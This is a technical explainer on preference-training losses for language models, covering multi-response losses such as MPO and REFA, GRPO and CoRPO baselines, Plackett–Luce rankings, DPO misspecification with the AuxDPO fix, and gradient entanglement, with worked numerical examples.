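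The evidence for putting several good responses in the numerator is weaker than the evidence for moving away from InfoNCA. In the table, REFA-Dynamic and the loss with a single winner each score higher on two models. The advantage of using several good responses is clearer when the loss includes a reference model. In *Multi-Preference Optimization*, MPO reached 18.4% on AlpacaEval 2 for both the Mistral and Llama 3 base models, while the loss with a single winner reached 15.2% and 17.3%, respectively.

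### The likeliest good response gains most

The push on each good response is proportional to its current share. Suppose two good responses have shares of 0.70 and 0.10, and two bad ones split the remaining 0.20. The pushes on the good responses are +0.175 and +0.025, so the one the model already favours gets seven times the push of the other, even though the other needs more help.

The ratings don't affect this ratio. If the likelier good response is rated 7 and the other 8, the loss widens the gap in favour of the worse one. If the two bad responses were rated 3 and 2, InfoNCA at tau = 2 would instead push the response rated 8 up by 0.475 and the one rated 7 down by 0.351. The split removes the competition between good responses, and this correction with it, so the loss doesn't depend on how the good group divides its total share.

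With a reference model, the good responses get equal pushes at the first step, and any difference that develops later tends to reinforce itself. Without a reference model, the pushes can be unequal from the start. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3, *REFA* sets beta to 10. At that value, one good response gets seven times the push of another if its average log-probability per token is only 0.19 higher, which means its tokens are about 21% more likely on average.

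All the upward pushes shrink as the bad group loses share, so training can stop before one good response takes over. This does not guarantee varied answers, however.

### Weights that weaken the push on the worst response

The plain split also ignores how far each rating is from the average. In a list rated 8, 5.1, 4.9 and 2, the average is 5. If the shares are equal, the responses rated 5.1 and 4.9 get +0.25 and −0.25, the same as the responses rated 8 and 2. A small error in a rating near the average can therefore reverse a full-strength push on that response.

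Both papers therefore offer weighted versions, W-MPO and W-REFA, which multiply each e^score by a weight that depends on how far the response's rating deviates from the average. The push formulas stay the same, except that weighted shares replace the model shares. A bad response's downward push now equals its weighted share, so a smaller weight weakens the push.

The sign of the deviation therefore matters. If the weight is exp(alpha × (rating − average)), the worst response has the smallest weight and gets the weakest downward push. Using the absolute deviation instead, exp(alpha × |rating − average|), gives it the largest weight in the bad group and the strongest push. The table uses alpha = 0.5 and equal starting shares.

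| Rating | No weights | Signed deviation | Absolute deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +0.250 | +0.047 | +0.311 |
| 7 | +0.250 | +0.029 | +0.189 |
| 3 | −0.250 | −0.047 | −0.189 |
| 2 | −0.250 | −0.029 | −0.311 |

Signed weights put the good responses in the right order and the bad ones in the wrong order. They also make every push in this list much smaller, because they act like a bonus added to the scores of well-rated responses, so the loss is computed as if the model already preferred those responses. Absolute weights have neither problem here. They also soften the boundary at the average. In the list rated 8, 5.1, 4.9 and 2, the two middle responses get pushes of only +0.095 and −0.095.

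The papers are inconsistent about whether the weights use absolute or signed deviations. The main text and printed code of *Multi-Preference Optimization* use absolute deviations, but an appendix with the detailed algorithm uses signed ones. The formula for W-REFA in *REFA* is also signed, so the paper's explanation that large deviations in either direction get more attention is wrong for the bad responses. Another appendix allows squared deviations and reports that squaring often worked best for REFA-Dynamic. Squares are positive on both sides of the average, so squaring pushes the worst response down hardest.

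In practice, the reversal in W-REFA is probably harmless. The formula multiplies alpha by beta, and the recommended values for the Mistral base model are 0.01 and 3, so a response rated one point lower gets a weight only 3% smaller. W-REFA scored 24.6% on AlpacaEval 2 with this model, compared with 22.8% for REFA-Dynamic, but weights this close to equal can hardly explain the gain.

The size of the weights in W-MPO is unclear. Gupta and colleagues recommend an alpha of 10 with a beta as low as 0.01. For a response three points from the average, the formula in the main text then gives a weight of e^30, about 10 trillion. The printed code divides by alpha and multiplies by beta, which gives e^0.003, or almost exactly 1. Weights that close to 1 could not explain why changing alpha alone reportedly moved the AlpacaEval 2 score between 14.4% and 20.3%, so the code that produced the results may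 differ from the printed version. W-MPO beat MPO on all four models, by 1.3 to 3.1 points, but it is hard to tell what weighting produced these gains.

### Poor lists and good lists

Whatever the weights, the loss raises the probability of responses rated above the average. The table shows this split for a list of poor responses and a list of good ones, rated from 0 to 10, with equal shares. It also gives the advantages used in GRPO, a reinforcement learning method.

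| List | Response rated | GRPO advantage | Split: net push | InfoNCA at tau = 2: net push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 1 | 3 | +1.51 | +0.25 | +0.177 |
| | 2 | +0.30 | +0.25 | +0.009 |
| | 1 (each) | −0.90 | −0.25 | −0.093 |
| 9, 8, 8, 8 | 9 | +1.73 | +0.75 | +0.105 |
| | 8 (each) | −0.58 | −0.25 | −0.035 |

In the first list, the average is 1.75, so a response rated 2 counts as good. The split pushes that response up as hard as it pushed the response rated 8 in the earlier list, and about 28 times as hard as InfoNCA does. In the second list, the average is 8.25, so three responses rated 8 count as bad.

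Changing one candidate's rating can change whether the loss pushes another response's probability up or down. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a list rated 10, 4, 4 and 1. The average is 4.75, so the loss pushes down the probability of both responses rated 4. If the best response were rated 5 instead of 10, the average would be 3.5 and the loss would push their probability up.

DPO also starts training by pushing the chosen response up and the rejected one down equally hard for a pair rated 2 and 1 as for a pair rated 9 and 8, because the ratings only decide which response is chosen.

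Raising the probability of a poor response can improve a model. If a response gains a little probability and all others lose it in proportion, the model's average rating rises exactly when that response is rated above the current average. Moving towards answers rated 2 and 3 therefore raises the average rating of a model whose own answers average 1.75, but lowers it for a model whose answers average 6.

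The average rating is a sensible threshold when the model being trained wrote the candidates, because it then estimates the average rating of the model's own responses. *UltraFeedback* contains responses from other models, some of them weaker than the model being trained. Their average rating is a poor estimate of the model's own, so the loss can teach the model to imitate answers worse than those it already writes.

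### Failed answers with a positive advantage

In reinforcement learning on problems with a right answer, critics make the stronger claim that a wrong answer should never get a positive advantage. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *CoRPO* that GRPO breaks this rule whenever rewards have several grades and a failed answer beats its group's average. For example, if four failed answers score −1, −2, −2 and −2, the average is −1.75 and the first answer has an advantage of +0.75 before scaling. This happens most often early in training and on hard problems, where most attempts fail. It can't happen when rewards only mark answers as right or wrong, because then no failure scores above the average.

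Their method, Correctness-Relative Policy Optimization (CoRPO), replaces the group average with

baseline = max(lowest reward that counts as correct, group average).

With a threshold of 5, the answers rated 3, 2, 1 and 1 get advantages of −2, −3, −4 and −4. The list rated 9, 8, 8 and 8 is unaffected because its average is above the threshold. CoRPO therefore stops raising the probability of poor answers but still lowers the probability of good answers rated below their list's average. Garg and colleagues want this downward pressure on good answers as an incentive to keep improving.

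The guarantee covers only the advantages, not the probabilities. Suppose a model can write only these four answers, each with probability 1/4. The probabilities must sum to one, so they can't all fall. Only the differences between the advantages affect how the probabilities change on average, and these differences are the same with a baseline of 5 as with the group average of 1.75. With either baseline, the answer rated 2 becomes more likely on average.

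A model can write far more answers than one group contains, so lowering the probability of all the sampled answers moves probability to answers outside the group. Over many groups, though, the average update has the same direction for any fixed baseline, because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the model's own answers. Using the group average as the baseline makes this update slightly smaller but doesn't change its direction. A fixed baseline changes the size and noise of individual steps. CoRPO can also change the average direction when some groups fall below the threshold and others don't, because its baseline then varies with the sampled answers.

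The average rating of a small group is a noisy estimate of the model's true average. Garg and colleagues note that groups usually contain 4 to 16 answers, and that in about half of them the sample average falls below the true average. An answer somewhat worse than the model's usual output can then get a positive advantage. Suppose the true average is 5 and a group's answers are rated 4, 3, 3 and 2. The group average is 3, so the answer rated 4 gets an advantage of +1 before scaling, even though it is below the true average.

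Garg and colleagues tested CoRPO by training Qwen3-8B, an open model, to judge pairs of candidate answers to coding or mathematics problems. Models trained with CoRPO on one subject did better on the other than models trained with GRPO. This result supports using a threshold, but doesn't show that rewarding failed answers caused GRPO's weaker transfer. Garg and colleagues also credit CoRPO's more cautious updates, which stop the model from concentrating on a few answers too early.

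Other methods for graded rewards still compare each answer with its group. *ODRPO* (2026) treats each reward level as a separate pass-or-fail test and adds up the advantages. With GRPO's scaling, the answer rated 2 in the list 3, 2, 1, 1 gets +1 for passing the test at level 2 and −0.58 for failing at level 3, a total of +0.42. Levels that no answer reaches contribute nothing, so the method can't account for the whole group being poor.

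### Absolute quality thresholds

A developer can instead remove poor lists from the data. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence that this helps. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with ordinary DPO on 30,000 pairs per experiment. Another language model scored the responses from 0 to 9. Training on pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 gave an average benchmark result 9.35 points higher than training on pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less. For comparison, the whole gain from preference training in a separate experiment in the paper was about 9.4 points.

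Part of this difference may come from the prompts. Those with no response rated above 6 are probably harder or less clear, and the model may learn less from them for that reason alone. The comparison also doesn't show whether the poor pairs made the model worse or merely failed to improve it.

He et al. recommend pairs in which both responses are of high quality and the scores differ by 2 or 3 points. Prompts whose responses varied little in score also gave better results than those with more variation, by 4.6 points on Arena-Hard. So when every response in a list is good, lowering the probability of one in favour of a slightly better one seems to be useful training. There is much less reason to raise the probability of the best response in a poor list.

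Some developers already use such a floor. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) did so for *LLM-jp-4*, a family of Japanese models. They sampled four responses per prompt and paired the best with the worst, keeping a pair only if the best response scored above 6 out of 10 for helpfulness and led the worst by at least 2 points. These rules would discard both the list rated 3, 2, 1, 1 and the list rated 9, 8, 8, 8. For safety prompts, the best response had to score above 3 out of 5 and lead by at least 1 point. About 155,000 pairs remained for the smaller of the two models.

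*REFA* and *Multi-Preference Optimization* describe no such floor for the responses that their instruction-tuned models generated. For each prompt, the model wrote five responses, and the top two became the good group and the bottom two the bad group. Larger samples make a floor less necessary. If each response has an independent 20% chance of being acceptable, a group of four has no acceptable responses 41% of the time, but a group of 16 has none only 3% of the time. On a hard prompt where the chance is 2%, even a group of 16 has none 72% of the time.

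The argument for a minimum standard is strongest in safety training, where the less harmful of two harmful answers is still unacceptable. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) describes a filter that discards any pair whose preferred response fails an absolute safety threshold, so that the model doesn't learn to rank harmful outputs. SafeDPO, a simpler method explained in *BSO* (2026), swaps the two responses when the preferred one is unsafe and the other is safe, but this can't repair a pair in which both are unsafe. Conversely, the procedure in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) selects a response to reject even when every candidate is safe and helpful.

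The split loss could also use a fixed cutoff instead of the average. With a cutoff of 6, the list rated 3, 2, 1, 1 would have no good group, and the developer would skip it. The list rated 9, 8, 8, 8 would have no bad group, so the good group's share would be 1 and every push would be zero. The list rated 8, 7, 3, 2 would get the same pushes as before. But the model would learn nothing from the difference between 9 and 8, which the results from He and colleagues suggest is worth learning.

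Any absolute threshold also needs ratings that mean the same thing for every prompt. A correctness test or a judge with a fixed scale can roughly provide this, but many reward models can't. *GOPO* (2026) points out that developers usually train reward models on comparisons, which teach the order of responses but not an absolute scale. A score of 6 can therefore mark a good response to one prompt and a poor response to another. *GOPO* trains only on the ranks of responses. This protects against rewards with an unreliable scale but discards any information about whether the best response in a group is good enough to imitate.

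## Rankings and many pairs: one response as both winner and loser

A ranking of four responses contains six pairs, and a developer can train on all of them by adding up their DPO losses. The two middle responses are each the chosen response in some pairs and the rejected one in others. Whether the loss raises or lowers a middle response's probability depends on its rank and on the scores the model already gives the responses. If the model can't satisfy all the comparisons at once, training can make the best response less likely than before.

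### Six pairs from four responses

When all scores are equal, each pair pushes its chosen response's score up by 0.5 and its rejected response's score down by 0.5. The best response wins all three of its pairs and gets a net push of +1.5. The second-best wins two and loses one, for a net push of +0.5. The third and fourth get −0.5 and −1.5. The pushes on the log-probabilities are beta times as large.

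In a list of K responses, the one at rank k wins K − k pairs and loses k − 1. At equal scores, its net push is (K + 1 − 2k)/2, so the loss pushes up responses ranked above the median and pushes down those ranked below it. As with a single pair, only the order of the ratings matters.

*Beyond Pairs* (2026) criticizes this practice, arguing that independent pairs give redundant or conflicting supervision. The six pairs produce twelve pushes of 0.5, a total of 6, but some cancel, so the sizes of the four net pushes add up to only 4. In very long lists, about half of the total cancels. This cancellation is not a fault in itself, because all six comparisons follow from one order and a model that can set each score freely can satisfy them all.

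### Scoring a whole ranking at once

The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to complete rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all K responses, then the best of the remaining K − 1, and so on. At each stage, the probability of choosing a response is its e^score divided by the sum of e^score over all the responses that remain. The loss is the negative log probability of the observed ranking.

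Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, derive the net push for this loss:

net push on rank k = 1 − (sum of the response's selection probabilities at stages 1 to k).

A response gains 1 at the stage where the ranking selects it, and loses its selection probability at every stage where it was available. At equal scores, those probabilities are 1/K, then 1/(K − 1), and so on, so the push is

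1 − (1/K + 1/(K − 1) + … + 1/(K − k + 1)).

The table gives the pushes for ten responses with equal scores.

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 45 pairs | +4.5 | +3.5 | +2.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 | −3.5 | −4.5 |
| Plackett–Luce | +0.90 | +0.79 | +0.66 | +0.52 | +0.35 | +0.15 | −0.10 | −0.43 | −0.93 | −1.93 |

The Plackett–Luce loss raises the response at rank 6, which is below the median. In the early stages, each response has many competitors and a small selection probability, so the loss pushes it down only slightly at each stage where it isn't selected. Only the lowest-ranked responses remain in the late stages, and they receive most of the downward push. The shortest list in which a below-median response rises has six responses, and the one at rank 4 gets +0.05. In a long list, the sum is close to −log(1 −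 k/K), which reaches 1 when k/K is 1 − 1/e, so the loss raises about the top 63% of the ranks.

If the model wrote the ten candidates itself, the loss therefore raises the probability of an answer slightly worse than the model's typical one. A developer can prevent this by ranking only the best few responses, an option that *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) develops. If the ranking stops after the top three of ten, the other seven all get −0.34.

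### How the pushes change as scores separate

A pair's push on its two responses shrinks continuously as its margin grows, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) derives for DPO. But the margins of different pairs grow at different speeds, so the net push on a middle-ranked response can change direction during training.

Take responses rated 8, 7, 3 and 2, and suppose the model has learned to tell the good ones from the poor ones but gives equal scores within each group. Let m be the good group's lead. In the sum of six pairs, the response rated 3 gets +0.5 from its comparison with the one rated 2, and −σ(−m) from each of the two comparisons it loses. Its net push is

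0.5 − 2 × σ(−m),

which is positive when m exceeds log 3, or about 1.1. With beta at 0.1, this corresponds to a difference of 11 between the log-ratios of the two groups. The table shows the pushes at equal scores and at a lead of 3.

| Rating | All pairs: equal scores | All pairs: lead of 3 | Plackett–Luce: equal scores | Plackett–Luce: lead of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +1.50 | +0.59 | +0.75 | +0.52 |
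| 7 | +0.50 | −0.41 | +0.42 | −0.39 |
| 3 | −0.50 | +0.41 | −0.08 | +0.43 |
| 2 | −1.50 | −0.59 | −1.08 | −0.57 |

Both losses now raise the response rated 3 and lower the one rated 7. Under Plackett–Luce, the response rated 3 starts to rise at a lead of only 0.35. These losses use only the order of the ratings, so they treat the gap between 3 and 2 the same as the gap between 7 and 3. Once the model has learned the larger distinction, most of the remaining training signal comes from the smaller ones. The split at the average rating would still lower both poor responses.

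This reversal would not occur with the loss summed over all six pairs if the scores started equal and each could move independently in small steps. The gaps between the first and second responses and between the third and fourth would then grow at least as fast as the gap between the second and third, and the middle two responses would keep moving in their original directions. The reversal requires a model that separates the good responses from the poor ones faster than it separates the two responses within each group. That is plausible when the two good responses resemble each other and so do the two poor ones.

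### Whether training on every pair hurts

Chen and colleagues tested two ways of using all four responses to each *UltraFeedback* prompt with DPO against the usual practice of keeping one pair. The win rates come from human judgements on the MT-bench questions.

| Pairs per prompt | MT-bench | AlpacaEval | Win rate against the one-pair model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response with one random other | 7.34 | 90.60% | 50.0% |
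| Best response with each of the others | 7.22 | 91.60% | 58.1% |
| All six pairs | 7.38 | 90.29% | 48.1% |

The differences are too small to establish their conclusion that training on all six pairs is harmful compared with simple pruning. The six-pair model did slightly better on MT-bench and fell behind on AlpacaEval by only two or three of the 805 prompts. MT-bench has only 80 questions, so chance could easily explain a win rate of 48.1%. The one-pair model also appears to be Zephyr-β, a published model with its own training recipe. Adding two or five comparisons per prompt brought no clear benefit, while InfoNCA, using the same four responses, scored higher than all three models on both benchmarks.

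Chen and colleagues attribute the result to the lack of a guarantee that summed pairs lead to the best model. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) gives such a guarantee for reward models trained on rankings split into pairs, if the rankings are random draws from the Plackett–Luce model. Pairs built from fixed ratings don't meet this condition, because a response rated 8 always beats one rated 7, and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows without limit. But InfoNCA at its default temperature of 0.01 has nearly the same property, so the missing guarantee can't explain much of the difference.

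The quality of the chosen responses may be a better explanation. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that this quality fundamentally limits how well DPO can perform. Three of the six pairs leave out the best response, and one of them has the third-best as its chosen response. Pairing the best response with each of the others makes it the chosen response in every pair. The model trained on those pairs had the highest win rate of the three models, but also the lowest MT-bench score.

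Yamashita and colleagues ran a cleaner test, in which the methods learned from the same kind of comparison. Their models wrote 8 or 16 responses per prompt, and automatic checks tested each one, for example by running a program on several inputs. One response beats another only if it passes every check that the other passes and at least one more. If each passes a check that the other fails, neither beats the other.

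One method summed the DPO losses over all such pairs. The paper's proposed method, POLPO, maximizes the Plackett–Luce probability that all the comparisons hold at once. If one response is correct, two are wrong, and all three have equal scores, the correct one has a 1/3 chance of ranking above both others. Multiplying the two pairwise chances of 1/2 gives 1/4, because multiplying treats the comparisons as independent even though they share a response. The table shows the percentage of test prompts for which the trained model's response passed every check.

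| Task | Model | Summed DPO pairs | POLPO | GRPO, rewarded for share of checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP (short Python problems) | Qwen3-0.6B | 39.7 | 44.7 | 42.5 |
| MBPP | Qwen3-4B | 66.3 | 67.9 | 66.6 |
| APPS (competition-style programming) | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 21.7 | 25.9 | 23.3 |
| IFM5 (prompts with one to five constraints) | Qwen3-4B | 61.0 | 61.3 | 57.1 |
| MulDimIF (constraints of varied kinds) | Qwen3-4B | 89.0 | 90.1 | 89.1 |

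Summing pairs did worse than POLPO on every task, although the gap on IFM5 is smaller than the variation between training runs. It did worse than GRPO on the programming tasks but clearly better on IFM5. Training on many pairs therefore seems to be an inefficient way to use a ranking, though it is not harmful in general.

Yamashita and colleagues also added fixed pushes to GRPO's update, set to the values POLPO would give when scores are equal. With this change, the smaller model reached only 40.5% on MBPP. This suggests that POLPO benefits from adjusting the pushes as the scores separate, though the two methods also differ in how they treat long responses and large updates.

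### Comparisons that the model cannot all satisfy

So far, a single set of scores could satisfy every comparison. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, study models that can't produce such scores. Their example has three responses, here called A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The model has one parameter, theta, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to

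A: e^theta, B: e^−theta, C: 1.

Training starts at theta = 0, where each response has a probability of 1/3 and the average reward is 1. A positive theta ranks the responses A, C, B, and a negative theta ranks them B, C, A. The correct order, B, A, C, is impossible because C is always in the middle. The model gets two of the three comparisons right with a negative theta, but only A over C with a positive one.

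The preference data follow the Bradley–Terry formula, so judges prefer B to A 73% of the time, A to C 73% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time. When judges compare the same pair repeatedly, the average push on the better response is the true preference probability minus the model's, or 0.73 − 0.5 = 0.23 at the start for A against C. Raising theta increases A's margin over C, but reduces B's margin over C by the same amount and B's margin over A by twice as much. The initial push on theta is therefore proportional to

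0.23 × (number of A–C comparisons) − 0.46 × (number of A–B comparisons) − 0.38 × (number of B–C comparisons).

With 50 comparisons of A with C and 5 of each other pair, the total is about +7.3, so theta rises and B becomes less likely. With 10 comparisons of each pair, the total is about −6.1, and theta falls. If the A–B and B–C counts are equal, the failure occurs when the A–C count is more than about 3.6 times either of them.

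The table shows the models after training. The results match the DPO formula with beta = 1, which also gives the row for data that compare only B and C.

| Training | A (reward 1) | B (reward 2) | C (reward 0) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO: A–C 50 times, A–B and B–C 5 times each | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| DPO: each pair 10 times | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
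| DPO: B–C only | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 1.75 |
| AuxDPO, on either of the mixed data sets | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 1.20 |

The uneven counts lower the best response's probability to 0.21 and leave the worst's at 0.32, so training makes the model worse. This failure is more severe than likelihood displacement, in which the chosen response's probability falls but still rises relative to the rejected one's. Here B's probability falls while that of A, a worse response, rises. Neither more data in the same proportions nor a better optimizer would help, because this theta is the exact minimum of the loss.

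With balanced counts, average reward doesn't fall, but the worthless response C still ends up more likely than A. The B–C row shows how discarding pairs can help. A is a winner against C and a loser against B, and this model can't fit both preferences. Developers who pair only the best response with the worst avoid this conflict.

### Why the counts matter

Behind the example is a theorem about the minimum of the DPO loss. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO finds the scores, among those the model can produce, that minimize

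Σ (number of comparisons of the pair) × KL(true preference probability, model's preference probability),

summed over all pairs. Each KL term is zero only when the two probabilities match. If the model can match every true probability, all the terms are zero at the minimum, and the counts don't matter. Otherwise some errors must remain, and the counts decide which ones. Statisticians call such a model misspecified.

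Gopalan and colleagues contrast this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the reward model is accurate, RLHF can't reduce the average reward at its optimum, because the language model can always be left unchanged. This comparison favours RLHF because it assumes an error-free reward model while restricting the language model. A reward model also has a finite number of parameters, and its errors can depend on the comparison counts.

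### The AuxDPO repair

AuxDPO adds an adjustable number, delta, to each response's score during training and discards these numbers afterwards. They give the loss enough freedom to match the true preferences. Unrestricted deltas could fit the data on their own and leave the model unchanged, so AuxDPO allows only combinations that would not alter the RLHF solution if a developer added them to the rewards. In symbols,

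Σ (reference probability × delta × gradient of the log-probability) = 0,

summed over the responses.

In the example, raising theta from zero raises A's log-probability and lowers B's at the same rate, so the constraint requires A and B to have the same delta. C's can be zero, because only differences between scores matter. With beta = 1, the three scores must then match the true rewards:

theta + delta = 1 for A, and −theta + delta = 2 for B.

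The solution is delta = 1.5 and theta = −0.5. All three preferences now fit exactly, so the result is the same for both sets of counts.

Gopalan and colleagues write that AuxDPO keeps the correct order, but its final probabilities still put C above A, as any negative theta does. AuxDPO also matches RLHF only approximately, because the proof assumes a beta large enough to keep the model close to its starting point, where its scores change almost linearly with the parameters. At beta = 1, the exact RLHF optimum has theta near −1 and an average reward of about 1.42, so AuxDPO moves only about half as far. DPO's failure in this example doesn't depend on a large beta, because this model's margins are exactly linear in theta. A larger beta makes DPO's move smaller but doesn't improve its direction.

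### How far this applies to large models

A language model can't represent every reward function, because it has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses. But the loss depends only on the responses in the training data, and Gopalan and colleagues note that these are usually far fewer than the parameters. If the gradients of these responses' log-probabilities are linearly independent, so that none is a weighted sum of the others, a small parameter change can produce any combination of small score changes. DPO can then fit all the training comparisons, whatever their counts.

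In that case, only deltas of zero satisfy AuxDPO's constraint. For large models, AuxDPO replaces the constraint with a penalty on each batch and adds a term that keeps the deltas away from zero. This version has a weaker link to the theorem. It also needs more memory. For an 8-billion-parameter model, most of the eight processors reserved about 81 GiB each, compared with 26 GiB for DPO.

Misspecification could still matter across prompts, because training on one prompt changes the answers to others. A data set could easily contain, for example, ten times as many prompts that test polite against rude responses as prompts that test true against false ones, even though it is unlikely to contain 50 judgements of one pair of responses and 5 of another. Gopalan (2025), in *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, points out that failures from misspecification are hard to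 anticipate because they depend on the preference data.

AuxDPO can improve on DPO in experiments on real models. Gopalan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a version of *UltraFeedback* with about 340,000 pairs, more than five per prompt on average. They tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. DPO lowered accuracy in some subjects, including history, where it fell from 38.1% to 32.6%.

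The experiments also varied how many of the model's parameters were trainable. If limited capacity causes DPO's failures, AuxDPO should help most when few parameters are trainable. AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO when only the last layer or a small set of added weights could change, as the theory predicts. But it also did better when every parameter could change, so part of its advantage may come from something else, such as deltas that absorb errors in individual labels. None of these experiments varied the comparison counts on a large model, so the reversal in the three-response example has not been tested at that scale.

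## Shared parameters: why both responses in a pair can rise or fall together

The one-parameter model in the previous section could not raise A without lowering B. A large model has many more parameters, but its responses still share them, so a DPO step can raise or lower the probabilities of both responses in a pair. This happens when the two responses' gradients point in similar directions and one gradient is sufficiently longer than the other. Both probabilities rise if the chosen response has the longer gradient and fall if the rejected response does. Yuan and colleagues call this effect gradient entanglement.

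### One step on one pair

The gradient of a response's log-probability lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the log-probability changes as that parameter increases. When the parameters change by a small amount, the log-probability changes by roughly the inner product of the gradient and the list of parameter changes, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries.

Let a be the gradient for the chosen response and b the gradient for the rejected one. A DPO step changes the parameters by C × (a − b), where C is the learning rate times beta times σ(−margin). C is always positive. Taking the inner product of this change with each gradient gives the result that Yuan and colleagues derive:

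change in chosen log-probability ≈ C × (‖a‖² − a·b)

change in rejected log-probability ≈ C × (a·b − ‖b‖²).

Here ‖a‖² is the squared length of a, and a·b is the inner product of the two gradients. If a·b were zero, the probability of the chosen response would rise and that of the rejected response would fall. A positive a·b works against both changes, because pushing the rejected response down also lowers the chosen one, and pushing the chosen response up also raises the rejected one.

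The chosen response therefore rises when a·b is less than ‖a‖², and the rejected one falls when a·b is less than ‖b‖². This leaves three possible outcomes:

| Gradient inner product | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Less than both squared norms | Rises | Falls |
| Between them, with the chosen response's norm larger | Rises | Rises |
| Between them, with the rejected response's norm larger | Falls | Falls |

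The chosen response cannot fall while the rejected one rises. That would require a·b to exceed both squared norms, but an inner product is never larger than the product of the two norms.

The next table works through an example and then swaps the norms. Changes are in multiples of C.

| Squared norm, chosen | Squared norm, rejected | Inner product | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Change in the gap |
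|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 | +3 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 | +3 |

In the first row, the upward push on the chosen response raises the rejected one by 5, while the downward push on the rejected response lowers it by only 4, so it still rises. In the second row, the downward push on the rejected response spills over and lowers the chosen one.

The gap between the two log-probabilities grows by 3 in both rows. In general, it grows by C × (‖a‖² − 2a·b + ‖b‖²), which equals C × ‖a − b‖². This can't be negative, so the gap never shrinks, whether the log-probabilities rise or fall.

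Dividing the inner product by both norms gives the cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The two responses move together when the cosine similarity exceeds the shorter norm divided by the longer one. In the example, the cosine similarity is 5/6, which exceeds the norm ratio of 2/3, so the two responses move together. If the norms are equal, the responses can't move together, however similar the gradients' directions are.

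Yuan and colleagues measured cosine similarities of roughly 0.8 to 0.9 between the gradients of the two responses in a pair while training models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to summarize posts. At those values, one gradient needs to be only 11% to 25% longer than the other for the probabilities of both responses to rise or fall together.

### Which response has the longer gradient

A response's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients, so longer responses tend to have larger gradients. Improbable tokens also contribute more than probable ones. A model computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary and turns these logits into probabilities with a softmax. If a token has probability p, increasing its own logit raises its log-probability at a rate of 1 − p, and increasing another token's logit lowers it at a rate equal to that other token's probability. At p = 0.99 all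 these rates are close to zero, but at p = 0.01 the first is 0.99.

DPO usually makes the rejected response less probable, which should increase its gradient norm and make further drops in the probability of both responses more likely. Consistent with this, Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected response had the larger gradient norm. *Rethinking DPO* similarly argues that the curvature of the logarithm amplifies the effect of the rejected response, even when both probabilities are moving in the intended directions.

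The same reasoning suggests that a joint rise is most likely early in training, on pairs whose chosen response is longer than the rejected one or less probable under the model being trained, for instance because a different model wrote it.

### Where the approximation stops holding

The formulas are first-order approximations that treat each log-probability as linear near the current parameters. Their error grows with the square of the step size. If training changes only the model's last layer, log-probabilities are concave functions of the parameters, so the linear estimate is never too low. The chosen response's log-probability can therefore fall even when the predicted change is a small rise.

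The formulas also assume that the parameters move along the gradient. Adam and similar optimizers, which are standard for language models, rescale the update for each parameter separately, so the plain inner product does not give the exact first-order change.

The formulas also describe training on a single pair, whereas in a batch, the change in a response's log-probability is the sum of contributions from every pair. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) compares the two cases. One step on a single pair raised the probability of the chosen response and lowered that of the rejected one. Responses similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely, while unrelated responses barely changed. With many pairs, the gradient from one pair affected related responses in others, which the paper suggests as a possible cause of likelihood displacement.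 A chosen response can therefore become less likely even if its own pair satisfies the condition for a rise.

### Losses that push with unequal strength

DPO's two pushes are equally strong, but those of other losses often aren't. Let d_w be the upward push on the chosen log-probability and d_l the downward push on the rejected one (w and l stand for winner and loser). The changes become

chosen ≈ learning rate × (d_w × ‖a‖² − d_l × a·b)

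rejected ≈ learning rate × (d_w × a·b − d_l × ‖b‖²).

The chosen response rises when a·b is less than (d_w/d_l) × ‖a‖², and the rejected one falls when a·b is less than (d_l/d_w) × ‖b‖². Increasing d_w/d_l makes it easier for the chosen response to rise and harder for the rejected one to fall.

If the inner product is positive, the preferred response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely only when d_w/d_l lies between a·b/‖a‖² and ‖b‖²/a·b. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this range the disentanglement band in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*. When ‖a‖² is 9, ‖b‖² is 4 and a·b is 5, the band runs from 0.56 to 0.80. Swapping the norms moves it to 1.25 to 1.80. DPO's ratio of 1 is too high for the first pair and too low for the second. No fixed ratio works for both pairs because their bands don't overlap.

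The range narrows as the gradients become more alike. At a cosine similarity of 0.85, the upper end of the range is only 1.38 times the lower end. The centre of the range on a logarithmic scale is ‖b‖/‖a‖, so the best ratio gives the response with the shorter gradient the stronger push.

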